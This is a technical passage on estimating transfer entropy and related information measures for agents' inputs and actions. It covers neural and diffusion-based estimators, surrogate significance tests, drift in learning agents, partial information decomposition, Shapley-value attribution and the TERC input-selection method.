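Kornai, Silva and Nikolaou (2025), in *AGM-TE*, instead compare two probabilistic forecasting models. One predicts the target from its own past, and the other also uses the source. The transfer entropy is the improvement in prediction. The method can also condition on further variables, and Kornai and colleagues applied it to recordings of neural activity with more than 250 dimensions. For an agent with discrete actions, it is enough to train two classifiers and test them on held-out steps. The difference between their average log losses, in bits, estimates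 the transfer entropy. Each loss tends to overestimate the conditional entropy it approximates, so the difference can be too high or too low.

*TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) estimates transfer entropy with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It adds random noise to the target's next value and trains a network to infer the noise, sometimes with only the target's past as context and sometimes with the source's past too. If the source's past adds no information, the two inferences agree. The squared difference between them, weighted and summed over all noise levels, gives the transfer entropy. The most direct version of the estimate can't be negative. The method assumes continuous values, so it suits a steering angle better than a choice of five buttons. Estimating both directions for a pair of one-dimensional series of 10,000 steps took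 about 20 minutes on one NVIDIA A100 processor.

### How the newer estimators compare

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested TENDE on simulated systems whose transfer entropy they could calculate exactly, using a benchmark that Kornai and colleagues had built. In one system, the target followed the source only when its own last value was above a threshold. The hardest tests had 70 dimensions. In some, 35 pairs of noise variables hid a single link, and in others 35 independent copies of the system ran side by side, which multiplies the true value by 35. The results for the threshold system are in nats, of which one is 1.44 bits:

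| Estimator | One link hidden in noise, 10,000 steps | 35 copies, 10,000 steps | 35 copies, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.42 | 14.53 | 14.53 |
| TENDE (most direct version) | 0.36 | 6.94 | 10.86 |
| AGM-TE | 0.31 | 6.79 | 6.50 |
| MINE | 0.15 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Transformer with a variational bound | −3.52 | −0.63 | −1.08 |

More data helped TENDE greatly and AGM-TE not at all, which suggests that the form of AGM-TE's forecasting models limited its accuracy. The ranking of the methods depends on the system. In a linear Gaussian system with one link hidden in noise, the true value was 0.13 nats. TENDE's four versions gave 0.20 to 0.25, AGM-TE gave 0.24, and MINE was slightly closer than any of them at 0.06. In 35 copies of the same linear system, AGM-TE was the most accurate in the direction with real influence, and TENDE's versions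 came within 0.15 nats of the true 4.47. All these results come from TENDE's developers, who ran the rival methods at their default settings.

Real recordings can't be checked this way. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues also analysed the heart and breathing record that Schreiber had used, and found two to three times more transfer from breath to heart than from heart to breath. They call this consistent with earlier work, but Schreiber had found the opposite.

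When the agent's reaction time is unknown, the computation needed for repeated fitting also matters, because TENDE has to train again for each history length. *ATEMPO* (Andrews, Kontras and colleagues, 2026) trains one diffusion network on many lengths at once by hiding different parts of the history. A grid of six source lengths and three target lengths then takes one fit instead of 18. Its average relative error on synthetic systems was 8.3%, the lowest of the methods compared.

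For an agent with a handful of actions and a few coarse inputs, counting with the Miller–Madow correction is adequate and much easier to check than more elaborate methods.

### Testing against chance

Even after correction, an estimate for an irrelevant input is rarely exactly zero. A surrogate test shows how large it could be by chance. The analyst shuffles the input's values in time, which breaks any link with the actions, and estimates the transfer entropy again. After 200 shuffles, the original estimate is significant at the 5% level if at most nine estimates from shuffled data equal or exceed it. The shuffled data have the same number of bins and steps as the original data, so their estimates share most of the original estimate's bias.

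With 200 surrogates, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. This is too high to pass a strict correction for testing many inputs. For example, twenty comparisons at an overall significance level of 5% require a threshold of 0.0025 each, and so at least 400 surrogates.

Shuffling also destroys the input's own pattern over time. Shifting the whole input series by a random amount and wrapping the end round to the beginning preserves that pattern and breaks only its alignment with the actions. TERC instead uses a random variable added to the inputs as its null model.

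Some analysts subtract the surrogate average from the estimate and report the remainder. *MixBench-TS* (2026) does this with a nearest-neighbour estimator and sets negative results to zero. The subtraction removes bias but is not a significance test, since many irrelevant inputs will score slightly above the surrogate average by chance. Setting negative results to zero makes irrelevant inputs look slightly informative on average.

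When transfer entropy is estimated from counts, a theoretical distribution can replace the shuffling. *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (Barnett, 2012) shows that the plug-in estimate, suitably scaled, follows a chi-squared distribution in long records when the true value is zero. In the example with 5 actions and 50 bins, the distribution has 4 × 49 × 5 = 980 degrees of freedom. An irrelevant input would then average 0.071 bits and exceed 0.076 bits 5% of the time.

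With Kirkley's correction, the sign of the estimate determines whether it is significant. The correction is based on the problem of sending the list of actions to a receiver who already has the past actions and the input. To use the input, the sender must first transmit a table of how often each action occurred in each group of steps. The standard formula leaves out the bits needed to send this table. Kirkley's "reduced" transfer entropy includes them, and is negative when the table takes more bits than it saves.

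In the example, a group of 40 steps can divide among 5 actions in 135,751 ways, so describing one group takes 17 bits and describing all 250 takes 4,263 bits. Without the input there are only 5 larger groups, which take 196 bits. Using the input therefore adds 0.41 bits per step. Once the receiver has the table, sending the actions takes about 0.31 bits less per step. The reduced transfer entropy is about −0.09 bits, so the analyst can dismiss the input without simulation.

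In Kirkley's tests, the standard estimate was biased upward for short records. For very noisy series with two possible values and three steps of history, it was about 35% of its maximum with 100 time steps and still about 5% with 1,000. The reduced measure removed this bias. In hourly air-quality data from 18 stations in Hong Kong, ordinary permutation tests found 93 significant links at the 5% level and 32 after correction for multiple comparisons, while the reduced measure found 20. No one knows the true number of links, so the smaller network is not necessarily better.

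Kirkley's reduced transfer entropy is less sensitive than the chi-squared test. In the example, an input would have to carry roughly 0.09 bits before its reduced transfer entropy became positive. An input that carried 0.02 bits would have a plug-in estimate of about 0.09, well above the chi-squared threshold of 0.076, yet Kirkley's measure would reject it. Kirkley defends the stricter standard by arguing that significance tests with a fixed threshold flag weaker and weaker links as records get longer. The stricter standard is reasonable for someone who wants a short list of the inputs that matter, but it is a poor way to show that an agent ignores a sensor.

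### Agents that are still learning

Surrogate tests assume that the statistics of the record do not change over time. Papadopoulos and Psannis measured what happens when they do change. Their Q-learning agents played 12,000 rounds of each of two games, a social dilemma about contributing to a common pool and a coordination race. As is usual in training, the agents began by acting at random and explored less and less until the exploration rate settled at 2% around round 7,800.

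To check the test on cases where the true influence was zero, they paired agents from separate runs, which had never met, and measured the transfer entropy from one agent's actions to the other's. They tested 2,000 pairs per game, each against 200 shuffles at the 5% level. The transfer entropy was significant in 100.00% of pairs in the social dilemma and 99.95% in the coordination race.

The cause is drift in both agents' behaviour during training. In the social dilemma, each agent cooperates about half the time early on and hardly ever at the end. A step on which one agent cooperates is therefore probably an early one, when the other often cooperated too. Shuffling spreads the source's cooperative steps across the whole run, which removes this coincidence from the surrogates and makes the real pair appear significant by comparison. Neither conditioning on the target's last action nor shifting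 the series in time removes the effect, and shifting still gave false-positive rates of 100% and 98.2%.

Several controls support this explanation. Simulated coin tosses whose probability drifted in the same way also gave 100%, and tosses with the same overall frequency but no drift gave 5.8%. Giving each agent its own exploration schedule made no difference. Holding exploration constant reduced the rate to 23.5%, so learning itself causes some of the drift. For agents with neural networks instead of tables, the corresponding figure was 44%.

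The experiment used one agent's actions as the source, but the same thing should happen with observations that drift during training. An agent's position or score usually drifts, because a better policy takes the agent to different places.

Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three main remedies. One discards the first 8,000 rounds. Another keeps everything but shuffles the source only within blocks of training time, 32 in all, so that the surrogates drift as the original does. The last adds the block number to the variables taken as known, and also shuffles within blocks. The false-positive rates, which should be about 5%, were:

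| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners | Coordination race, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Take the block as known | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

None of these methods works in every case. Shuffling within blocks was the only one that kept the false-positive rate at or below the expected level in both of the original set-ups, and it was also the best at finding weak links. When the researchers made one agent copy the other's previous action on 4% of steps in the social dilemma, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, compared with 58.0% for taking the block as known and 48.5% for discarding the early rounds. It does worse when the real influence is a slow trend, because the surrogates then also contain that influence. It also fails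 when drift is fast enough to change behaviour appreciably within a block, which raised the false-positive rate to 31.75%.

Other remedies also have drawbacks. Replacing each series with its step-to-step changes brought the rate down to 5.0%, but this measures how changes in one series predict changes in the other, which is a different question. Comparing many independent runs at the same round avoids pooling over time. It gave 1 false positive in 30 tests in one game and 2 in 30 in the other, but each test needs dozens of training runs.

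An analyst who still has the agent can avoid most of the problem by recording new trajectories with learning switched off. Drift within an episode may remain, for instance if the agent always starts in one corner and ends in another. In that case, the analyst can make surrogates by swapping the input's whole series between episodes of equal length, so that each value stays at the same time step.

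### Signs of a bad estimate

The easiest check is to repeat the estimate on half the record. The bias of the counting estimate is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so the estimate for the irrelevant 50-bin input would be about 0.14 bits on 5,000 steps, 0.07 on 10,000 and 0.035 on 20,000. An estimate that keeps falling as data accumulate is mostly bias, while one that keeps rising, as TENDE's does in the test with 35 copies, is still too low.

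True transfer entropy is never negative, though its local values can be. A slightly negative average is usually harmless. Papadopoulos and Psannis got mutual information values as low as −0.00014 bits because of the Miller–Madow correction, and treated them as zero. The −3.52 nats in the benchmark is more serious, because an error that large could just as easily hide a real influence. Kirkley's measure is designed to allow negative values.

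Using more bins can raise a score through bias alone. With 10,000 steps and 5 actions, an irrelevant input scores 0.013 bits with 10 bins, 0.07 with 50 and 0.14 with 100. The throttle that copies its signal exactly also scores higher with more bins, but because finer bins capture more of the signal. Recording more steps distinguishes the two cases, since the bias shrinks and the throttle's score does not.

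Finally, the analyst can add an input that cannot matter, such as a column of fresh random numbers with the same number of bins as the real inputs. If it scores above zero, the analyst can disregard roughly that much of each real input's score. Good estimators can fail this check too. In the linear system with 35 copies, TENDE's four versions reported 0.20 to 0.39 nats in the direction where the true value was zero. The control has to be random because an input that the agent ignores may still have a true transfer entropy above zero, as the dial did with 0.172 bits.

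## Dividing credit among inputs that overlap or act together

Even with unlimited data and a perfect estimator, there may be no single answer to how many bits each input supplied. The signal that the copying agent follows had a transfer entropy of 0.333 bits on its own and 0.161 bits once the dial is known. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the signal and the dial share some information about the action. Other inputs predict the action only in combination.

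### Three policies and three scores

Suppose an agent sees two inputs, each set to 0 or 1 by a new fair coin toss at every step, and chooses its action deterministically from them. Under the copy policy, the two inputs are always equal and the action repeats their value. Under the other two policies, the inputs are independent. The action is 1 only when the inputs differ under the exclusive-or policy, and only when both are 1 under the AND policy. Past actions don't help predict the next one in any of these cases, so mutual information and transfer entropy are equal.

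An input's pairwise score is its mutual information with the action, ignoring the other input. Its leave-one-out score is the rise in uncertainty about the action when the analyst drops that input and keeps the other. Its Shapley share uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, credits each with the information it adds to those already included, and averages each input's credit over every possible order. Two inputs have only two orders, so the Shapley share is the average of the pairwise and leave-one-out scores.

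| Policy | Both inputs together | Pairwise score of each | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| Exclusive-or | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| AND | 0.811 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.406 bits |

Under AND, the action is 1 on a quarter of steps, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. The action is always 0 when one input is 0, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that input is 1, so knowing one input leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. Each input's pairwise score is therefore 0.311 bits. Knowing the other input as well removes the remaining 0.5 bits, which is that input's leave-one-out score.

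The two leave-one-out scores under AND sum to 1 bit, which is more than the action's entire entropy. Under the copy policy they sum to zero, although the inputs completely determine the action, while the pairwise scores sum to 2 bits. So neither kind of score is a share of a total. Shapley shares add up correctly, but they are the same for copy and exclusive-or, even though hiding one input from an observer makes no difference under copy and makes the action unpredictable under exclusive-or.

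### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that inputs carry about a target into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. With two inputs, unique information is what only one of them carries. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the other two kinds with letters. Two copies of the same letter carry redundant information. An encrypted letter and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it carry synergistic information, because neither reveals the message alone.

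With R for redundancy, S for synergy, and U₁ and U₂ for the unique parts, the decomposition has to satisfy three equations:

I(X₁; A) = U₁ + R

I(X₂; A) = U₂ + R

I(X₁, X₂; A) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

Subtracting the second from the third gives the information that the first input adds when the second is already known:

I(X₁; A | X₂) = U₁ + S.

Conditioning on the second input therefore removes the redundancy, R, and adds the synergy, S. The pairwise score is U₁ + R and the leave-one-out score is U₁ + S, so the gap between them is R − S. The Shapley share, U₁ + (R + S)/2, splits redundancy and synergy equally between the inputs, so it cannot distinguish copy from exclusive-or.

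The same equations hold for transfer entropy if we also condition every term on the last action. For the copying agent, the dial's transfer entropy is zero once the signal is known. If no part can be negative, the dial's unique information and the synergy are therefore both zero. All 0.172 bits of the dial's transfer entropy are then redundant, and the signal has 0.161 bits of unique information.

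### Why the parts have no agreed size

Three equations cannot fix four unknowns. Sometimes the requirement that no part be negative settles the matter, as it does for the copy policy (1 bit of redundancy) and the exclusive-or policy (1 bit of synergy). It does not settle the AND policy. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, compare what several published measures give for AND. Their redundancy figures fix the other parts:

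| Measure | Redundancy | Unique to each input | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.311 bits | 0.189 bits |
| Dependency constraints | 0.082 bits | 0.229 bits | 0.271 bits |
| Minimum mutual information | 0.311 bits | 0 | 0.5 bits |

The argument for zero redundancy is that the inputs are independent and so share no information. The argument for the upper end of the range is that both inputs give the same kind of information about the action, since a 0 on either input rules out an action of 1. Van Santen and colleagues consider both ends defensible, because the entropies do not determine whether the 0.311 bits from one input have the same content as the 0.311 bits from the other.

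Since the first measures of redundancy, it has been difficult to distinguish inputs that carry the same information from inputs that carry the same amount. Suppose an agent with four actions reports two independent coin tosses, one from each input. Williams and Beer's original measure finds 1 bit of redundancy because each input carries 1 bit about the action, even though the two bits are unrelated. Now suppose both inputs show a shared toss, each also shows a private toss, and the action reports the shared toss and whether the private ones differ. This agent plausibly has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Yet for both agents, every pairwise and leave-one-out score is 1 bit and the total is 2 bits. Telling the agents apart therefore requires a measure that uses more of the probability distribution than these scores do.

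Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on the best one. Some of the properties that researchers want are incompatible. For example, they want every part to be non-negative, and they want the redundancy between two inputs to equal their mutual information when the target is a copy of them. Both properties can't hold when an action reports two independent fair coin tosses and a third input that shows whether they differ. Any two of these inputs determine the third, so the action is equivalent to a copy of any pair. Each pair is also independent, so its redundancy must be zero. The three inputs then contribute 1 separate bit each, but the action has only four equally likely values, or 2 bits of entropy, so some part must be negative. Several newer measures allow negative parts, which are interpreted as misinformation.

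The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) describes an example in which four measures assign no unique information to either source, while three others classify all the information from each source as unique. A result for "unique information" is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst names the measure.

Van Santen and colleagues prove three bounds that hold under every measure without negative parts. If an input's leave-one-out score exceeds its pairwise score, synergy is at least the difference. If the pairwise score is larger, redundancy is at least the difference. If one input has a higher pairwise score than the other, its unique information is at least the difference between those two scores. The inputs to the AND agent therefore act together under every such measure, but whether they overlap depends on the measure.

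### The argument that transfer entropy is not a flow

Transfer entropy is a mutual information conditioned on the target's own past, which counts as the second source. Williams and Beer (2011) showed that it equals the source's unique information plus the synergy between the source and the target's past. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) argue in *Information Flows?* that transfer entropy therefore does not measure information flow. In their definition, information flows from a source to a target only if the cause of that information lies solely in the source's past.

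The first example from James and colleagues has the same structure as the agent that repeats or switches its last action according to the signal, where the transfer entropy is 1 bit. An analyst who started with the signal, which predicts nothing by itself, and then added the last action would instead credit the whole bit to the agent's own past. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to both inputs together and that transfer entropy overstates the flow by assigning it to the signal.

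In their second example, the target is the exclusive-or of two independent series. The transfer entropy from each series is zero, although both influence the target, so the measure now understates influence. Conditional transfer entropy detects the influence but assigns 1 bit to each source, a total of 2 bits for a target with only 1 bit of entropy. A network diagram with an arrow for every positive pairwise transfer entropy would show three unconnected points. They recommend hypergraphs instead, in which one link can join more than two variables.

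The arithmetic is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. The definition of flow excludes any response that depends on context, but someone studying the switching agent would surely want to count its reaction to the signal. James and colleagues do not object to transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, but they reject interpreting it as a mechanism that moves information from one place to another.

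Nothing like the first example can occur with a memoryless agent if the source includes every input. The last action then adds nothing to what the inputs reveal about the next action, so the last action's unique information and the synergy must both be zero. All of the transfer entropy from the inputs as a group is unique to them. The difficulty returns when the analyst tries to divide that total among separate inputs.

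### Proposals for separating the modes

*Modes of Information Flow* (James et al., 2018) distinguishes three kinds of information that help predict the target. Intrinsic flow is available only from the source's past, shared flow is available from either the source's past or the target's past, and synergistic flow is available only from the two pasts together. Delayed mutual information is the sum of intrinsic and shared flow, and transfer entropy is the sum of intrinsic and synergistic flow. Once intrinsic flow is measured, subtracting it from each sum gives the other two.

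For this they borrow an idea from cryptography. One person knows the source's past, a second knows the target's present value, and an eavesdropper knows the target's past. Intrinsic flow is the rate at which the first two could agree on a secret key that the eavesdropper cannot work out. This rate is hard to calculate, so in practice they use an upper bound, the intrinsic mutual information:

I(S; A ↓ A′) = minimum of I(S; A | Ā′),

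where A′ is the last action and Ā′ is any blurred version of it. The minimum runs over every way of blurring, including leaving A′ intact and discarding it altogether.

For the switching agent, discarding the last action brings this minimum to zero, so its whole bit of transfer entropy is synergistic. For the copying agent with the persistent signal, no blurring brings the value below 0.333 bits, so its transfer entropy is entirely intrinsic. The other 0.198 bits of mutual information are shared. The agent that copies a blinking lamp without error has 1 bit of shared flow and no intrinsic or synergistic flow, so the decomposition at least detects a link that transfer entropy misses.

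James and colleagues recorded whether 252 stocks and the S&P 500 index rose each day from 2000 to 2008. Intrinsic flow was significant from the index to 80 stocks, but from no stock to the index. There was shared flow from 134 stocks to the index, because a stock's past overlaps with the index's own past. Delayed mutual information alone could have made those stocks appear to lead the index. Significance tests on intrinsic flow produce more false positives than tests on transfer entropy, so James and colleagues advise using transfer entropy to test for a link and intrinsic flow to measure its strength.

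The intrinsic measure does not settle the dispute over unique information, because it does not fit the equations of partial information decomposition. *Disentangling high order effects in the transfer entropy* (2024) instead computes the transfer entropy from a source while conditioning on different sets of other variables. The lowest value counts as unique information. The drop from the pairwise value to the lowest counts as redundancy, and the rise from the pairwise value to the highest counts as synergy. With only one other variable, this is the Hi-Fi measure, and redundancy and synergy can never both be nonzero. The result for the agent that reports a common toss and compares private ones would therefore be the same as if each input had supplied 1 unique bit.

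Williams and Beer's result for heart rate and breathing may also partly reflect their measure of redundancy rather than the patient. They found that the part of the transfer entropy that does not depend on the target's state, which is the source's unique information, was consistent with zero. Their measure is among those that leave the least unique information. At the Hi-Fi end of the range, unique information equals the smaller of the delayed mutual information and the transfer entropy, so it would be positive wherever both of those are.

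An experimenter who can set the inputs can avoid some of these problems. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) defines the parts of the decomposition under an intervention that sets the sources independently and at random. Each source's unique information is then the information it provides about the target by itself, and the remainder is synergy. The copy policy's two inputs never differ in a passive record, but this intervention would make them differ on some steps and show which one the agent reads.

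Murphy and Yin (2024), in *Which bits went where?*, divide transfer entropy by finding which variations in the source's past and the target's future make it up. They use the information bottleneck, a method that compresses a variable while keeping what is relevant to another. If an agent's thermometer could show 50 different readings and the agent reacted only to whether the temperature was above freezing, a good compression would keep only that distinction. They tried the method on synthetic processes and on recordings of a mouse's behaviour and neural activity. The method describes what the agent responds to within an input, which no score in bits does, but it does not determine how to divide credit for information that two inputs share.

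### Shapley values for reinforcement learning agents

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) apply Shapley's method to agents in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, and call the result SVERL. For one state and one action, SVERL takes the probability that the policy gives to the action, subtracts the action's average probability over the states the agent visits, and divides the difference among the inputs. Each input's share is therefore measured in probability rather than bits.

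If v(C) is the probability of the action when only the inputs in the set C are known, input i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in C arrive before i.

This is the only formula that satisfies four conditions. The credits must add up to the difference being divided. The credits for a mixture of two policies must be the two policies' credits mixed in the same proportions. Inputs that contribute equally to every set must receive equal credit. An input that contributes nothing to any set must receive no credit.

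Suppose the AND agent sees two 1s and picks 1. The probability of that action was 0.25 before any input was known, 0.5 with one known and 1 with both, so each input receives 0.375. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the probability of picking 1 falls from 0.25 to zero. The input showing 0 receives −0.375 and the input showing 1 receives +0.125.

These values each explain one decision and can be positive or negative, like local transfer entropy, whereas transfer entropy describes a whole record. Averaging them over the record does not give a useful overall score, because under SVERL's usual way of handling unknown inputs, each input's credit for a given action averages exactly zero across the states the agent visits, whatever the policy. A Shapley score for the whole record has to divide a different quantity, such as the average prediction error. When that error is log loss, the result is the Shapley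 share in bits from the three-policy comparison.

SVERL can also divide the agent's expected total future reward, called the expected return, among its inputs. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that follows road signs showing the direction and distance of its destination. At the first junction the sign makes it turn right, but a left turn leads to an equally short route, so the sign receives credit for the behaviour but none for the return. Transfer entropy cannot be used to divide the return in this way, since its formula does not include rewards.

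Every Shapley explanation depends on what the analyst assumes about unknown inputs. Beechey and colleagues mainly average the policy over the states compatible with the known inputs. The vehicle meets only two signs, one pointing right at 10 miles and one pointing left at 2 miles, so either the direction or the distance identifies the turn. Each receives 0.25 for the right turn, although the vehicle follows only the arrows. The copying agent's dial likewise gets a Shapley share of 0.086 bits, although it has no effect on the action.

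The alternative is to fill in unknown inputs with values drawn independently of the known ones. An input that the policy ignores then always receives zero credit. But the analyst has to run the policy on signs that do not exist, such as an arrow pointing right at 2 miles, and a neural network's output for them may be meaningless. The analyst also needs access to the policy itself, because the record contains no such signs.

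### Groups of redundant inputs

Groups of inputs can also overlap. For example, three inputs together may carry the same information as a fourth, so the fourth would be enough on its own but none of the other three would.

Shapley values reflect this difference. Suppose the first three inputs are independent tosses, the fourth shows whether an odd number of them came up 1, and the action copies the fourth. The fourth input adds the full bit unless it is added last, as it is in a quarter of orders, so its share is 0.75 bits. The other three split the remaining 0.25 bits equally, getting 1/12 of a bit each. If the fourth input instead lists all three tosses and the action repeats the list, the fourth gets 1.5 bits and the others get 0.5 bits each. In both cases the fourth input, which is enough on its own to determine the action, gets the largest share.

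If an agent has 20 identical copies of the one input it needs, each copy has a share of 0.05 bits, and an analyst who discards everything below 0.1 bits will discard them all. Leave-one-out scores also fail here because every copy scores zero, so TERC adds a search over redundant subsets. A share of 0.75 bits also does not show that the agent reads the fourth input, because an agent that looked only at the three tosses and worked out the answer would produce the same record.

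### Reporting the scores

The most useful practice is to report each input's pairwise and leave-one-out scores side by side, along with the information that all the inputs carry together. A higher pairwise score means that the input overlaps with others, while a higher leave-one-out score means that it acts jointly with them. Both scores must condition on the same past actions, or the difference between them will include information from the agent's history.

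*A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) argues that conditional scores are strictly preferable to unconditional ones for choosing variables. That is right about synergy, but conditioning on every other input gives both duplicates in the copy policy a score of zero. The paper's algorithm avoids this by adding inputs one at a time and conditioning only on those already chosen, so it keeps one duplicate. However, this kind of search has nothing to condition on at the first step, so both exclusive-or inputs score zero.

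Two ratios from *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) summarise the whole agent. The first is the sum of the pairwise scores divided by the total information, and the second is the sum of the leave-one-out scores divided by the same total. The paper proves that the first ratio is the average number of inputs that could each supply a given piece of information alone, and that the second is the average number whose loss would make it unavailable. Neither ratio depends on the choice of decomposition. The ratios are 2 and 0 for the copy policy, 0 and 2 for exclusive-or, and 0.77 and 1.23 for AND. The number of quantities to calculate grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas exact Shapley values for ten inputs require all 1,024 subsets.

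The gap between an input's two scores shows only the difference between redundancy and synergy. The agent that reports a common toss and compares private ones has no gap, because its one bit of redundancy cancels its one bit of synergy. With three or more inputs, both scores can be zero for every input even when the agent depends completely on those inputs. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that this happens when any two inputs together reveal the information but no single input does.

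For example, let the first two inputs be drawn independently and uniformly from 0, 1 and 2, and let the action be the second minus the first, modulo 3. Let the third input be twice the second minus the first, also modulo 3. Any one input leaves all three actions equally likely, but any two determine the action. Every pairwise and leave-one-out score is therefore zero, even though the inputs together carry 1.58 bits of information about the action.

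Estimation error can also create a gap between the pairwise and leave-one-out scores. In a record of 10,000 steps with on-off inputs and actions, the counting bias in a pairwise score is only 0.00007 bits. A leave-one-out score that conditions on ten other inputs has 1,024 combinations to account for, which raises the bias to about 0.07 bits. Without correction, an input that the agent ignores would appear to act jointly with the others.

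## Finding the inputs a trained reinforcement learning agent acts on

Designers often give a reinforcement learning agent more inputs than it needs because they can't tell in advance which ones will matter. Unnecessary inputs tend to slow learning, so TERC uses the leave-one-out score to narrow down the inputs. Westphal and colleagues look for the smallest set of inputs that leaves no more uncertainty about the trained agent's actions than the full set does. Several sets can qualify, because when two inputs are duplicates, either one can be kept.

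Westphal and colleagues describe the result differently in their 2024 preprint and the 2026 journal version. According to the preprint's abstract, the algorithm provably excludes inputs that have no effect on the agent's final performance. According to the 2026 abstract, it excludes inputs that do not affect the agent's policy during learning. The later wording fits the method better because the score depends on actions, not rewards.

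### From a trained agent to a shorter list

The procedure starts with an agent trained on every available input until its performance stops improving. The analyst collects inputs and actions from the agent's trajectories and estimates each input's leave-one-out score with MINE, the neural estimator of mutual information. One network estimates how much information the full set of inputs carries about the action, a second estimates this without the input under test, and the score is the first estimate minus the second. In the preprint, both networks have a single hidden layer of 50 units, and Westphal and colleagues run each estimate ten times.

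The preprint's pseudo-code has an error in the MINE formula. It takes the logarithm of eᶠ for each shuffled pair and then averages, so the logarithm and the exponential cancel. The correct bound takes the logarithm of the average of eᶠ over the shuffled pairs.

After training, the analyst sets a threshold by adding a column of random numbers that the agent never saw and estimating its score in the same way. An input passes if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above the upper end of the random column's interval. Both intervals assume that the estimates are normally distributed.

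This rule is stricter than an ordinary test at the 5% level. If all the estimates are independent and equally noisy, an irrelevant input passes about 0.3% of the time. With 47 irrelevant inputs, the expected number of false passes is about 0.13. However, repeated estimates on one agent's trajectories capture only the estimator's noise, not the differences between training runs, which can be large.

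The last step is to train a new agent on the inputs that passed.

### Redundant inputs and the three algorithms

The simplest version of TERC scores every input against the full set and keeps those with positive scores. It fails when inputs duplicate each other. Both inputs score zero under the copy policy, so this version drops both, and the retrained agent has nothing to act on.

Westphal and colleagues state this as a lemma about two separate groups of inputs that can replace each other. Removing either group must leave the uncertainty about the action unchanged, removing both must raise it, and neither group may contain an input it doesn't need. If such a pair exists, the simple rule loses information. Their first theorem is that the simple rule finds the smallest sufficient set when no such pair exists.

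The preprint's definition misses the case of three identical inputs. If an agent copies a coin toss that three inputs display, no two single inputs meet the definition, because removing both still leaves the third. A pair of inputs and the remaining one do not meet it either, because one member of the pair is unnecessary. The theorem should then apply, but all three inputs score zero and the simple rule keeps none of them.

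An exhaustive algorithm is meant to fix the simple rule. It starts with the inputs the rule keeps and goes through every subset of those it rejects. When a subset reduces the uncertainty about the action, the algorithm looks for other subsets that supply the same information and adds the smallest. According to the second theorem, this always produces the smallest sufficient set. The search requires a prohibitive amount of computation, since 22 rejected inputs have about 4.2 million subsets and 47 have about 141 trillion, and each subset needs several neural estimates.

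The printed steps also appear not to guarantee the theorem's result. In one counterexample, three inputs each show one toss, a fourth lists all three, and the agent repeats the fourth. If the search reaches the single tosses first, it adds the first toss, because no other subset supplies exactly that one bit. It then adds the second toss and a third input, although the fourth input alone would have been enough. A safer search would start from the inputs that the simple rule keeps, try additions from smallest to largest, and stop at the first set that leaves no more uncertainty than the full set.

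The practical version of TERC tests inputs one at a time and removes any that score zero before testing the next. Under the copy policy, it removes the first input, which scores zero, and keeps the second, which then scores 1 bit. For the agent that subtracts one input from another modulo 3, it removes the first of the three inputs and keeps the other two, which still determine the action.

The number of tests equals the number of inputs. The third theorem guarantees the smallest sufficient set if groups of inputs that can replace each other are always the same size. Westphal and colleagues say that many practical problems meet this condition, including all those in their own experiments.

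Even without that condition, if the scores are exact, the sequential version ends with a set that keeps all the information about the action and contains no unnecessary inputs, though a smaller set may exist. It loses no information because removing an input with a score of exactly zero leaves the uncertainty about the action unchanged. An input that passed its test can't become unnecessary later, because removing other inputs never creates a new substitute for it.

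The order in which the analyst tests the inputs can change which ones remain. For example, one agent observes three tosses and a fourth input that shows whether an odd number of them came up 1, and it copies the fourth input. If the analyst tests the fourth input first, it scores zero and the analyst removes it, leaving all three tosses. If the analyst tests it last, only the fourth input remains.

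Because the scores are estimates, an input with a small positive true score can score no higher than the random column and be removed. The information lost is the sum of the removed inputs' true scores, each taken when that input was removed. Many small losses could add up, so it is worth re-estimating the total information for the final set.

### Tests on synthetic data

Westphal and colleagues first tried the method on two tables of 10,000 rows. Each row had six binary inputs and a target calculated from them. Three inputs were independent coin tosses, and the target was 1 when all three were equal. In the first table, the other three inputs all copied the first toss. In the second, each copied a different toss.

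Under that rule, the target has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and knowing any two tosses leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about it. In the first table, the exact scores are therefore 0.5 bits for each of the two tosses without copies and zero for the other four inputs. In the second table, all six inputs score zero, so the simple rule would keep none of them. The sequential version found a sufficient set of three inputs in both tables.

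The comparison also included permutation importance and ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI). Permutation importance shuffles one input's values and measures how much worse a predictive model then performs. UMFI removes from the other inputs any information about the input being tested, then measures how much that input improves prediction. Neither method identified any useful input in either table. Westphal and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among more than two inputs.

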